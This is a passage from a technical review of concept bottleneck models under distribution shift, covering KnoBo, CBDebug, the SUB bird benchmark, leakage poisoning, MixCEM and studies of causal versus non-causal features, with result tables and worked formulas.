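| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

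KnoBo scored 41.8 percentage points higher than the fine-tuned end-to-end network on reversed X-rays and 22.9 points higher on reversed skin images. Its shift gap on X-rays was also much smaller, at −30.9 points compared with −79.7 for the fine-tuned network.

KnoBo averaged only 58.8% on the X-rays, not far above guessing, and scored below 50% when the nuisance was the patient's age (38.8%) or position (45.3%). On those two datasets, its predictions still matched the planted correlation more often than the disease. Much of its gain over the fine-tuned network reflects how badly that network did. When the nuisance was the source collection, the fine-tuned network got 0.1% of the reversed cases right, so its predictions depended almost entirely on the collection.

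On the datasets without a planted correlation, KnoBo beat the fine-tuned network on X-rays but trailed the linear classifier by 0.7 points. On skin images, it trailed the fine-tuned network by 6.2 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the skin result to the captions, which were written by a model instead of doctors and gave the concept encoders poorer labels.

The same figures give a rough estimate for shifts milder than a complete reversal. Suppose the tie holds for a fraction p of the patients at a new hospital and is reversed for the rest. On X-rays, the fine-tuned network should be right in 96.7p + 17.0(1 − p) percent of cases, and KnoBo in 89.7p + 58.8(1 − p) percent. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.86. If the tie still holds for nine patients in ten, the fine-tuned network is more accurate. If the tie disappears (p = 0.5), KnoBo is right in 74% of cases and the fine-tuned network in 57%.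 For skin images the break-even point is about 0.70. As with the causal predictor in the treatment example, KnoBo's smaller shift gap makes it more accurate only when the tie has weakened enough.

### What besides interpretability explains the gain

Named concepts are only one of several differences between KnoBo and the fine-tuned network. The other rows of the table give a rough estimate of where the 41.8 points on X-rays came from.

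Freezing the network and training only a linear classifier on its features raised accuracy on the reversed images from 17.0% to 30.7%. This model has fewer trainable parameters with which to learn the shortcut, but it is no more interpretable.

To separate the effect of knowledge from that of interpretable structure, Yang and colleagues tuned the network on the same concept labels that KnoBo's encoders use, then fitted a linear classifier to its unnamed features. This raised accuracy by another 24.4 points, to 55.1%. KnoBo itself, with its named bottleneck and its penalty on the signs of the weights, added the remaining 3.7 points.

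For skin images the same three steps contributed 4.5, 7.0 and 11.4 points, so the bottleneck looks more important there. But most of KnoBo's lead over the model tuned on concept labels comes from the one dataset where the nuisance was the hospital, on which KnoBo scored 77.5% and the other model 27.9%. On the other four skin datasets, KnoBo's lead averaged 3.6 points. (KnoBo's individual skin results average 71.9%, slightly more than the 70.5% in the paper's summary.) The contributions of the three steps are also only approximate, because the steps aren't strictly cumulative. KnoBo's encoders use the network from before it was tuned on concept labels.

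The two rival concept models suggest that using named concepts does little by itself to make a model robust to the shift. LaBo's label predictor takes only named concepts as input, but LaBo chooses those concepts with the help of the confounded training images. It also doesn't train an encoder for each concept. Instead, it uses an image-and-text network tuned on medical images to score how well an image matches the concept's description. On reversed images, LaBo was 4.1 points better than the linear classifier on unnamed features for X-rays and 0.7 points worse for skin images. PCBM-h uses KnoBo's list of concepts but also lets unnamed features contribute to the answer. It did no better than the linear classifier, presumably because it could still use the shortcut through the unnamed features.

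Yang and colleagues also removed parts of KnoBo one at a time. They report an overall score that averages accuracy on the confounded and ordinary datasets.

- When they replaced the trained concept encoders with simple image-and-text matching, the score fell from 73.7 to 69.9 on X-rays and from 78.2 to 73.4 on skin images.
- Without the penalty on signs, it fell to 71.7 on X-rays and barely changed on skin images, at 78.1. The researchers say that the penalty consistently improved accuracy on the reversed images.
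- With 100 reports per concept instead of 2,000, the X-ray score was still 72.1.
- When GPT-4 wrote the concepts without reading any medical articles, the X-ray score was 72.9 and the skin score 77.7. The articles in the method's title therefore added less than a point.

Having fewer inputs is another possible explanation, because a label predictor with 150 inputs has less capacity to learn shortcuts than one with many hundreds. To test this, Yang and colleagues gave KnoBo a random subset of the concepts and the linear classifier an equal number of randomly chosen network features. KnoBo did better at every size, so the number of inputs cannot fully explain the difference.

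The concept labels from images without the planted tie seem to matter most. On X-rays, a model can use those labels without a named bottleneck and keep most of the benefit. Names did make the labels easier to produce, because a language model can search a report for "lung opacity" but not for an unnamed network feature. The penalty on signs also depends on names, because nobody can say in advance whether an unnamed feature should count for or against a disease.

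### Robust features without names

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, found that networks trained on biased datasets often contain much better features than their predictions suggest. If these networks contained only shortcuts, a developer who wanted robust features would have to supply them, and named concepts would be an obvious way to do so.

One of their tests used Waterbirds, a simpler dataset similar to TravelingBirds, with two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, and two types of background, water and land. Of its 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land and 184 a landbird on water. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst. A model that relies on the background can have high average accuracy and still fail on waterbirds on land.

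Uselis and Oh froze published networks that other people had trained on biased datasets, then fitted a new linear classifier to the features at each layer, using the original biased training images. They compared the last layer of features, which is the usual choice and feeds the network's own classifier, with the best of the earlier layers.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, last layer | Worst-group accuracy, best earlier layer |
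|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA (hair colour, tied to sex) | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA (several ties at once) | 20.8% | 46.0% |

They suggest that the last layer has become too specialised to the training data, perhaps by memorising the few images that break the correlation. To check, they measured how far test images lie from training images of the same group, relative to the distances among the training images themselves. For the rare groups in the two face datasets, the two sets were further apart in the last layer than in earlier ones.

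The gains were smaller for other types of shift. With noise or blur added to the images, the best earlier layer was 1 to 5 points more accurate on average. For drawings, silhouettes and other changes of style, the average gain was 2 points or less. The method also needs some shifted data. Uselis and Oh fitted the classifiers on biased images alone, but they picked the layer by its accuracy on validation images from the shifted conditions. The best layer varied from one dataset to another, so a developer without shifted images wouldn't know which one to use.

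Their study shows that comparing a concept bottleneck with an ordinary end-to-end model can overstate the bottleneck's advantage, because a different classifier on the end-to-end model's unnamed features may be far more robust than the model's own predictions. The study includes no concept bottleneck, so it doesn't show that unnamed features are more robust than named ones.

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether the meaning of the concepts affects robustness. Its bottleneck model divides an image into regions, scores the concepts in each region, and learns how much weight to give each region. In training, a penalty keeps the concept scores close to those of a general image-and-text network, so that the "beak" score continues to measure beaks. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 71.3% with the penalty and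 72.0% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Giving all regions equal weight lowered accuracy to 66.5%, and using the whole image as a single region lowered it to 68.7%. The model's robustness thus came partly from its ability to focus on the bird, while preserving the concepts' meanings made no measurable difference.

The model beat an end-to-end network, which scored 60.0%. Two methods that use background labels for the training images, but no named concepts, scored higher than both, at 86.0% and 92.9%.

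### When the shortcut has a name

A concept list can also include the nuisance itself. Eisenberg and colleagues built Pawrious, a dataset of computer-generated dogs in which 90% of companion dogs stand in snow and 90% of working dogs in jungle. The end-to-end network had a worst-group accuracy of 75.6%. Two earlier concept bottleneck models, which score each concept once for the whole image, reached 46.7% and 19.3%. According to Eisenberg and colleagues, such a model can pick up snow or jungle among its concepts and pass the background straight to the label predictor. Their own model, which can give the background regions little weight, reached 87.4%.

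A person can at least see "snow" in the list of concepts and delete it. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, studied how much this helps. They used two types of bottleneck. In one, the concepts are words, including likely shortcuts such as "beach" and "forest" that they added deliberately. In the other, the concepts are recurring image patches that a person interprets by looking at examples. Six computer science students marked the concepts they thought were irrelevant to the task. For the word-based model, the language model GPT-3.5 also did this separately.

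Deleting the marked concepts left two problems. The remaining concepts could still carry information about the background, and a model that had relied heavily on the deleted concepts might have little else to base its predictions on. Ordinary retraining on the same biased images didn't reliably fix these problems. In one Waterbirds model, retraining replaced the deleted background concepts with "water" and "bamboo".

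Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. It first records how strongly each deleted concept was active in each training image. It then trains a classifier to tell the real pairings of these activations with class labels from randomly shuffled ones. If the classifier gives an image a probability η of coming from the shuffled set, the image gets the weight

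u = η / (1 − η).

A waterbird on water gets a low weight because it is typical of the biased data, while a waterbird on land gets a high weight because it looks more like a shuffled pairing. In one session, the average weights were 0.6 and 7.1, respectively. The method also blends pictures of the deleted concepts, such as bamboo, into the low-weight images without changing those images' labels, then retrains the model.

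The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs, and its nuisance variable is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

| Concepts, dataset and who marked them | Original | Deletion only | Deletion and ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, Waterbirds, students | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| Patches, MetaShift, students | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
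| Words, Waterbirds, students | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Words, MetaShift, students | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |
| Words, Waterbirds, GPT-3.5 | 25.8 | 2.5 | 38.0 | 58.3 |
| Words, MetaShift, GPT-3.5 | 84.5 | 79.6 | 83.0 | 87.5 |
| Words, CelebA, GPT-3.5 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 22.2 | 51.3 |

Deletion alone made the word-based models worse in every case. These models used only about 10 to 30 concepts, so they had few left to use, whereas the patch-based models had 100 to 200 and improved slightly. CBDebug improved every model, but some of the largest gains only raised accuracy on the worst group to about 50%, the level of guessing with two classes. On CelebA, the gain also came with a drop in average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

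In this method, the names help a person find the shortcut, and the new weights then account for much of its removal. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the word-based models did slightly better with the new weights alone than with the full method.

Other methods can weight training images without using named concepts, based on which images a network gets wrong or finds hard. Enouen and Galhotra tried two of these on the patch-based models. The better one reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift, compared with 79.4% and 57.3% for CBDebug. CBDebug's lead over this method, which needs no human judgment, is small given that CBDebug's results varied by 3 to 4 points between sessions.

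Students' agreement on what to delete also varied by type of model. Average agreement between pairs who reviewed the same patch-based model was 98% on Waterbirds and 82% on MetaShift. For the word-based models, whose concepts are easier to read, it was only 51% and 45%.

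## Are the named concepts still read correctly?

Most of these experiments scored the final answer, which is a poor guide to whether the concept readings are right.

### How answers and concepts come apart

A bottleneck model can reach right answers through wrong concepts, because its label predictor only needs numbers that differ between classes. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, demonstrated this with nonsense concepts. Many recent bottlenecks need no human concept labels. An image-and-text network scores how well each image matches a concept's written name, and a linear layer learns to reproduce those scores from image features f(x). A second linear layer then predicts the answer, so the model computes

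W_f (W_c f(x)) = (W_f W_c) f(x),

where W_c turns features into concept scores and W_f turns scores into answers. The product W_f W_c is a single matrix. With enough concepts, the model can therefore match an ordinary linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues tried random strings such as "hboxpfschan" and, separately, vocabulary from an article on Roman law. Both models were more than 85% accurate on photographs of 100 kinds of object.

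One proposed remedy is to put a non-linear step inside the concept encoder. With this change, replacing sensible concept names with nonsense reduced accuracy by about 25 percentage points, from about 85% to roughly 60%. That is still far above the 1% expected from guessing.

An attacker can also change the concepts a model reads from an image without changing the predicted label. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes attacks that add or remove concepts in this way by making small changes to the image.

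The reverse failure, in which the concepts are right but the answer is wrong, can happen when the concept list is incomplete. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) produced this failure with computer-generated robots of two types, which differ in their body parts, including their feet. The feet can be pointy or flat and come in ten shapes. The training images showed only six of these shapes, and the concept list named those six. In the test, 40% of the robots had one of the other four shapes. For these robots, "absent" is the correct value for all six foot concepts, so the label predictor can't tell whether the feet are pointy or flat.

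Even when the researchers set every concept to its true value, the model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. With a single concept for pointy or flat feet, the figures were 91% and 93%. A user who checked the six readings of the feet one by one would have found no errors.

### Birds with one attribute swapped

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, tested whether concept encoders rely on the feature they name. They generated 38,400 pictures of birds, 50 for each of 768 pairings of a species with an attribute it lacks, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown.

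An image generator asked for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary Blue Jay. The generator starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. To get the yellow crown, Bader and colleagues ran it twice in parallel from the same noise, once for the altered Blue Jay and once for any bird with a yellow crown. At each step they averaged the two noise predictions wherever these were similar and kept them separate elsewhere. They linked the two pictures strongly at first and more weakly later, so that the Blue Jay took on the yellow crown but kept its other features. They then discarded the second picture.

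They then filtered the results in three stages.

- **Species.** They kept 33 species for which a separate bird classifier recognised all 20 trial pictures.
- **Pictures.** They generated 500 pictures for each of 1,485 pairings and asked a vision-language model which attribute each bird had. They kept the 50 correct pictures in which that model was most confident, and dropped any pairing with fewer than 50.
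- **Human checks.** Volunteers examined 40 random pictures for each attribute. The researchers dropped attributes that the volunteers confirmed in fewer than 90% of cases, along with individual pairings that looked wrong.

In a further test, people asked to choose the attribute they saw from a list picked the new one 94.0% of the time. The table compares them with concept models trained on the original bird photographs. "New attribute" is the percentage of the time the model predicted the swapped-in attribute, and "old attribute" is the percentage of the time it correctly left out the one that was replaced. The test covers the 17 attributes that the two datasets share.

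| Model | Training labels | New attribute | Old attribute | Concept accuracy, original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, parts trained separately | By species | 40.8 | 51.6 | 96.7 |
| Bottleneck, parts trained together | By species | 34.3 | 54.0 | 96.9 |
| Concept embedding model | By species | 45.7 | 87.2 | 81.3 |
| One network per concept | By species | 0.4 | 100.0 | 79.4 |
| Bottleneck, parts trained separately | By image | 32.8 | 73.6 | 85.3 |
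| Bottleneck, parts trained together | By image | 27.1 | 67.1 | 86.0 |
| People | – | 94.0 | 96.8 | 82.5 |

Bader and colleagues point out that every model detected the new attribute less than 50% of the time, which is worse than random yes-or-no answers. That comparison is a little harsh, because a model that answered "absent" to everything, as the separate networks for each concept nearly did, would score 0% on new attributes and 100% on old ones. The average of the two scores is fairer, since random answers and constant "absent" answers both get 50%. By that measure, the bottlenecks trained on species labels scored 46% and 44%, the concept embedding model (a variant described below) 66%, and people 95%. The concept embedding model gets some information from the altered part of the bird, but the ordinary bottlenecks do no better than guessing.

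The best clue to the cause is that the bottlenecks trained on species labels still predicted the old attribute in almost half of the pictures, although it was no longer there. For a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, one model predicted exactly the concepts of an ordinary Blue Jay. It had apparently identified the species and then output that species' usual attributes.

The species labels encourage this because they assign every bird of a species the same concept values, set by a majority vote of the annotators. An encoder can therefore avoid training errors on Blue Jays by recognising the species and outputting a fixed list, without detecting the crown. Sometimes the labels penalise an encoder for reading the photograph correctly. For the 17 shared attributes, annotations of individual photographs agreed with the species label only 57.5% of the time.

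Labelling each image separately didn't solve the problem. The models predicted the old attribute in 26% and 33% of pictures, down from 48% and 46%, but they also missed the new attribute more often. Weighting labels by the annotators' confidence lowered detection of the new attribute further, to between 6% and 13%. Species labels are therefore only part of the explanation. Real Blue Jays have blue crowns, so an encoder can predict crown colour from the rest of the bird however carefully people label the photographs. Bader and colleagues suggest that the training data contain too few combinations of attributes. Sharing concepts across species made the background a poor shortcut in the TravelingBirds experiment, but an encoder can still use the rest of the bird as a shortcut.

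Training on far more data helps only partly. Bader and colleagues also tested six vision-language models, which learn from large collections of captioned images and serve as encoders in many label-free bottlenecks. These models chose one attribute from each group, or none, so random guessing would find the new attribute 9.3% of the time. The best model found it 46.8% of the time, while people found it 92.4% of the time. The models still chose the old attribute in 18% to 27% of pictures, two to three times the rate expected from guessing.

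The benchmark compares photographs of ordinary birds with generated pictures of altered ones, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from the pictures' artificial look. Some pictures also drifted from the intended species, and volunteers recognised 27 of the 33 species more than half the time. But a general failure to understand generated pictures wouldn't readily explain why the models kept reporting the old attribute. The benchmark gives strong evidence that these encoders rely on the species, though the effect could be larger or smaller on photographs of unusual birds.

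### Leakage poisoning

Whether an expert's corrections repair the answer after a shift depends on what else reaches the label predictor.

Concept lists are often incomplete, so many developers add a side channel, which carries information about the image to the label predictor without passing it through the concept values. Some models add unnamed numbers alongside the concepts. A concept embedding model replaces each concept's single number with a longer list of numbers computed from the image, which can also hold other details. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) measured how much side channels add to accuracy under training conditions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for bird and animal species, with the full concept list and with a random subset of it. MixCEM is their own model.

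| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 71.2 | 71.4 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| Plain bottleneck | 71.0 | 56.5 | 87.5 | 76.3 |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| MixCEM | 76.5 | 74.5 | 89.9 | 88.7 |

With short lists, the plain bottleneck lost 11 to 15 points and the models with side channels lost little.

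The researchers then added specks of noise to the test images, setting up to 10% of the colour values to their minimum or maximum. They simulated an expert who replaces randomly chosen groups of related concepts with their true values. The next table gives accuracy on birds with the full list of concepts. The side-channel model is a post-hoc bottleneck (one built on top of an already trained network) with an extra path added.

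| Share of concept groups corrected | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck, clean images | 71.0 | 80.4 | 90.4 | 95.4 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| Plain bottleneck, noisy images | 14.4 | 38.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 | 96.6 | 98.0 |
| Side-channel model, clean images | 71.8 | 76.3 | 80.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 88.1 |
| Side-channel model, noisy images | 4.3 | 9.8 | 18.7 | 28.6 | 40.6 | 50.3 |

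Neither model is accurate on noisy images without expert correction. Correcting 40% of the groups raises the plain bottleneck's accuracy to 78%, while the side-channel model reaches only 50% even after the expert corrects every group. Without the side channel, the same post-hoc bottleneck reached 84% after full correction, so the side channel accounts for a loss of about 33 points.

In the plain bottleneck, each correction replaces a number that came from the noisy image. After the last correction, the label predictor receives the same inputs as it would for a clean image, so its accuracy is the same for noisy and clean images. In the side-channel model, information from the noisy image still reaches the label predictor after all the corrections, in a form that did not appear in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

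A side channel doesn't make up for a missing concept after a shift, either. In the robot test, the concept embedding model was 87.6% accurate after full correction, about the same as the end-to-end network's 88%. Skirzyński and colleagues found that the model's internal numbers contained information about the unseen foot shapes, but a classifier trained on familiar robots could not use it reliably. A probe trained on robots with the new shapes could tell pointy from flat feet with 99% accuracy, while a probe trained on the familiar shapes was only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones.

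### Closing the side channel when uncertainty rises

MixCEM keeps the side channel but reduces its influence when a concept prediction is uncertain. If p is the predicted probability that a concept is present, the uncertainty is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when the encoder is certain and 1 when p = 0.5. For each concept, the model learns one fixed vector that means "present" and another that means "absent". It adds information r(x) from the image to each of them:

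vector used = fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) r(x).

About 92% of the image information gets through at p = 0.99, but only about 3% at p = 0.6. The method works if shifted images make concept predictions less certain, as they did for the noisy birds. After training, the researchers also use held-out data to adjust the probabilities to better reflect how often the encoder is right.

During training, MixCEM also has to predict the label from the fixed vectors and the true concepts alone. The fixed vectors therefore carry as much as possible of the information the label predictor needs, so the model can still work when the predictor receives little else.

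Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested several shifts besides specks of noise:

- They blurred, shrank, rotated and rescaled images. With images at a quarter of their original size and all concepts corrected, MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate than the concept embedding model.
- They trained models to judge the sum of 11 handwritten digits, with five of the digits as concepts, and tested them on photographed house numbers. After full correction, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points higher than that of the concept embedding model, which did poorly on this task anyway.
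- They used TravelingBirds. With a short list of concepts, MixCEM did best on the swapped backgrounds. With the full list and no corrections, the plain bottleneck beat it.

MixCEM mainly makes an expert's corrections more effective. Without corrections, it still performed poorly on noisy images. With 22 bird concepts and 5% noise, it was 29.7% accurate and the concept embedding model was 24.1% accurate, compared with about 74% for both on clean images.

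All of these shifts change the image but not the relationship between the true concepts and the answer. If that relationship changed, as it would under a new grading scale, correcting the concepts would not fix the answers.

MixCEM also depends on the encoder's predictions being uncertain when they are wrong. If the encoder assigns a probability near 1 to a blue crown on a yellow-crowned Blue Jay, H(p) stays near 0 and the side channel stays open. Rising concept uncertainty is therefore a useful sign of noise or blur, but it may not occur with the kind of errors found on the swapped birds.

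### Adapting a bottleneck while it is in use

Choi and colleagues proposed a way for a model to adapt to a new setting using unlabelled images from it, without an expert correcting each case. Their models represent each concept as a direction in a foundation model's feature space and score it by how far an image's features extend in that direction.

The method assigns each new image a provisional label from the more confident of two classifiers, both of which use the foundation model's unnamed features. One is a zero-shot classifier, which matches images to class names without task-specific training, and the other is a linear classifier trained on the original data. The method then changes the concept directions so that the scores for each provisional class resemble that class's scores in the original data, refits the label predictor, and adds new concept directions.

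The table shows accuracy in the new setting, averaged over classes, for two kinds of bottleneck before and after adaptation.

| New setting | Zero-shot classifier | Linear classifier | Bottleneck with concepts from a general list | Bottleneck with concepts learned from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, changed backgrounds | 61.1 | 54.1 | 32.0 → 60.7 | 45.0 → 61.1 |
| MetaShift, changed surroundings | 94.7 | 80.4 | 84.5 → 93.7 | 90.5 → 93.8 |
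| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 66.7 | 84.1 | 82.6 → 84.4 | 89.8 → 85.1 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 51.9 | 55.3 | 51.5 → 53.9 | 72.3 → 70.8 |
| Tissue slides, other hospitals | 84.6 | 93.7 | 89.7 → 91.2 | 95.0 → 92.5 |

In all ten comparisons, adaptation helped when the better of the two classifiers on unnamed features was more accurate than the bottleneck, and hurt when that classifier was less accurate. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the foundation model's unnamed features, through the provisional labels. Without true labels from the new setting, a developer can't easily tell in advance whether adaptation will help.

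It is also unclear whether the concepts keep their meaning after adaptation. When the method changes a concept direction, it rewards scores typical of the provisional class, so a bird provisionally labelled a Blue Jay is pushed towards a Blue Jay's scores, whatever colour its crown is. A penalty limits this drift by keeping the new directions close to the old ones. Even so, higher accuracy after adaptation doesn't show that the "blue crown" score still tracks blue crowns, so the concept scores need to be checked again.

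### What a user can infer from a concept readout

If a model in a new setting identifies a bird as a Blue Jay and lists a blue crown among its concepts, the crown can't be treated as independent evidence for the answer, because the model may have inferred it from the species. One test is to cover the crown and see whether the model's value for that concept changes. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment of this kind by Raman and colleagues, in which bottleneck models still gave values for concepts that the researchers had completely hidden. The test gives only a rough indication, though, because a covered image is itself unusual.

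Many readouts can also contain an error even when average concept accuracy is high. If a readout has 27 concepts and the errors are independent, an error rate of 1% per concept leaves at least one error in 24% of readouts, and a rate of 3% leaves at least one in 56%. Skirzyński and colleagues saw an effect of this size in a model that checks Sudoku boards through 27 yes-or-no concepts, one for each row, column and block. At a lower image resolution, each concept detector was only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

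It also matters which concepts are wrong. In the robot task, a simulated expert and a language model each corrected concepts with about 80% accuracy, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, and the language model's only 11%. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

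Users therefore need accuracy figures for each concept, measured on cases from the new setting that people have labelled by looking at the feature itself. Those cases should include unusual combinations, because more photographs of ordinary Blue Jays would not have exposed the problem with crowns. The sample must also be fairly large, because a concept that is wrong 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of passing 30 checks without an error.

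Before relying on expert corrections, a developer can run a test that needs no expert. Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of the model's concept values to yes or no. Rounding leaves the model's yes-or-no answers about the image unchanged, so a model that uses only the stated concepts should lose little accuracy. In models whose concepts came from automated labelling or automated concept lists, rounding lowered accuracy about as much as replacing the concept values with ground-truth labels did. In one of these models, correcting every concept had lowered accuracy from 72% to 54%. The label predictor had been using information leaked through the exact decimal values, and any correction, however accurate, erased it.

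## Comparisons across real populations, hospitals and datasets

Researchers created the swapped backgrounds, altered birds and noisy images. To study unplanned shifts, they train models on data from one real setting, such as a group of hospitals, and test them on data from another. They then compare accuracy and shift gaps across different sets of features or kinds of model.

The results show how models handle shifts of the size and kind that occur in practice, at least between places that collect data for research. It is harder to tell from them why one model did better than another, because two hospitals can differ in their patients, their equipment and the way their doctors record a diagnosis, all at the same time. A model with more features may also do better because it has more information, even if that information is no more stable.

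### Sixteen tasks with named columns

Nastl and Hardt ran this kind of comparison on 16 tables of data about people, with tasks such as predicting who has diabetes, is unemployed, votes or dies in hospital. Each table was divided into domains. For diabetes, the domains were defined by race, so the researchers tested the models on people from racial groups that were not in the training data.

They sorted the columns by consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. This is how they sorted the columns for diabetes:

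| Group | Rule | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, sex, marital status, having smoked in the past |
| Arguably causal | All the causal columns, plus any that plausibly affect the outcome, even if it may also affect them | Adds obesity, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health and use of health care |
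| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attack, stroke, health insurance |

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain, so obesity is only arguably causal. Of the 25 columns in this task, 4 were causal, 17 arguably causal (including those 4) and 6 anti-causal.

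For each set of columns, Nastl and Hardt trained several kinds of model, including ensembles of decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They tuned each method over 50 trials and picked the version with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The main results came from about 42,000 trained models.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every column had the highest accuracy both in and out of distribution, within statistical error. The arguably causal columns also did at least as well as the causal ones in every task. The size of the advantage varied, with the plotted out-of-distribution accuracies spanning about one percentage point for diabetes and about 20 for income.

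Using every column didn't generally produce a larger fall in accuracy, either. The fall was significantly smaller than with the causal columns in 7 of the 16 tasks. The causal columns had the smaller fall only for deaths in hospital, where the model achieved it by predicting the more common outcome for everyone. Models restricted to causal columns predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone in 7 tasks, so their shift gaps are weak evidence about the stability of causal relations.

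Five tasks had anti-causal columns, which record effects of the outcome. Models using only these columns did no better in-distribution than always predicting the more common outcome, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out of distribution. Surprisingly, adding the columns to the causal or arguably causal ones improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks. By the minimax theorem, relying on effects of the outcome is risky because their link to it could change completely. In these tasks, that link evidently did not change enough to cancel the columns' benefit.

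Nastl and Hardt checked whether mistakes in sorting the columns could explain the results. They removed causal columns one at a time, added single columns to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the columns for each task. The only subsets that clearly beat the full set were in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. All of these subsets left out the column for the skill being tested, such as rounding, even though that skill almost certainly affects whether the student answers correctly.

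Algorithms that search for causes automatically did not select better variables. One well-known method, the PC algorithm, identified any causes in only 4 of 14 tasks. For unemployment, it listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause, though this is better described as a result of being unemployed.

These results are consistent with the minimax theorem, because the tables probably don't meet its conditions. A survey rarely records every cause of an outcome, and the strict selection discarded many plausible ones. In the hospital-deaths task, only 5 of 7,491 columns counted as causal. Causal relations can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt cite evidence that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

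They also suggest why using all the columns might work. Suppose two domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and the best prediction for each kind is the same in both. A model that has learned those predictions will then be the best model in both domains.

Every column in the study has a human name, so it doesn't compare named variables with learned features. It is evidence against restricting a concept bottleneck model to concepts that are known causes. That restriction would often be impractical in medical diagnosis anyway, because concepts such as lung opacity are usually effects of the disease.

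### Unstable causes and stand-ins for hidden ones

Machlanski and colleagues argue that many of the columns labelled causal did not have the stable relation to the outcome that the theory requires. They examined the income, public health insurance and voting tasks, where using all the columns had given the largest advantage. Many of the causal or arguably causal columns had the largest conditional shifts, including place of birth and race for income, and age and difficulty with vision for health insurance. Many of the non-causal columns hardly shifted. They conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or unmeasured variables were affecting the relations.

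They also ran a small simulation in which the non-causal columns were unstable. The outcome was

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal column, r holds the other columns, and s sets the strength of their link to the outcome. In training, s was 1. When it stayed at 1 in the test, the model with all the columns did better, and when it changed to −1, the model with only x did better.

As in the hospital treatment example, the causal model wins only once the link has weakened enough. If r is unrelated to x and there is plenty of training data, the two models are equally accurate at s = 0.5, when the link has fallen to half its original strength. (In this formula, y is computed from r, so the simulation shows the danger of unstable links in general, whether or not they are causal.)

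Unmeasured variables may also explain why non-causal columns helped. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the result to hidden confounders, which affect both the features and the answer, as income does in the example of diet and health. When a confounder's distribution shifts, a non-causal column that tracks it can make up for some of the effect.

Suppose a town's records include a diet score X and a health score Y, but not income U. The records also include the size of each person's home, W, which reflects income but has no effect of its own on health. Let

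X = U + S,  Y = X + U,  W = U + V,

where S has variance 1, V has variance 0.25, and U has variance 1 and averages zero in the training town. All three are independent. A model that sees only diet does best by guessing that U is X/2. A model that also sees home size does best by guessing (X + 4W)/6. If average income in a new town is higher by m, the mean squared errors are

diet only: 1/2 + m²/4,  diet and home size: 1/6 + m²/36.

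At m = 2, the diet model's error rises from 0.5 to 1.5, while the error of the model that also uses home size rises only from 0.17 to 0.28. Adding home size, the non-causal column, improves accuracy in both towns and reduces the loss of accuracy in the new one. This works only if home size has the same relation to income in both towns. If average income is unchanged but homes in the new town are 2 units larger at every income, the error of the model with home size is 1.94, while the diet model's is still 0.5.

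Reddy and colleagues put their argument in terms of mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and I(A; B | C) measures the same thing when C is already known. Let φ be the features a model extracts, Ŷ its prediction and E the environment, such as the town. Then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ)] + ½[I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y)] − I(φ; Y | Ŷ).

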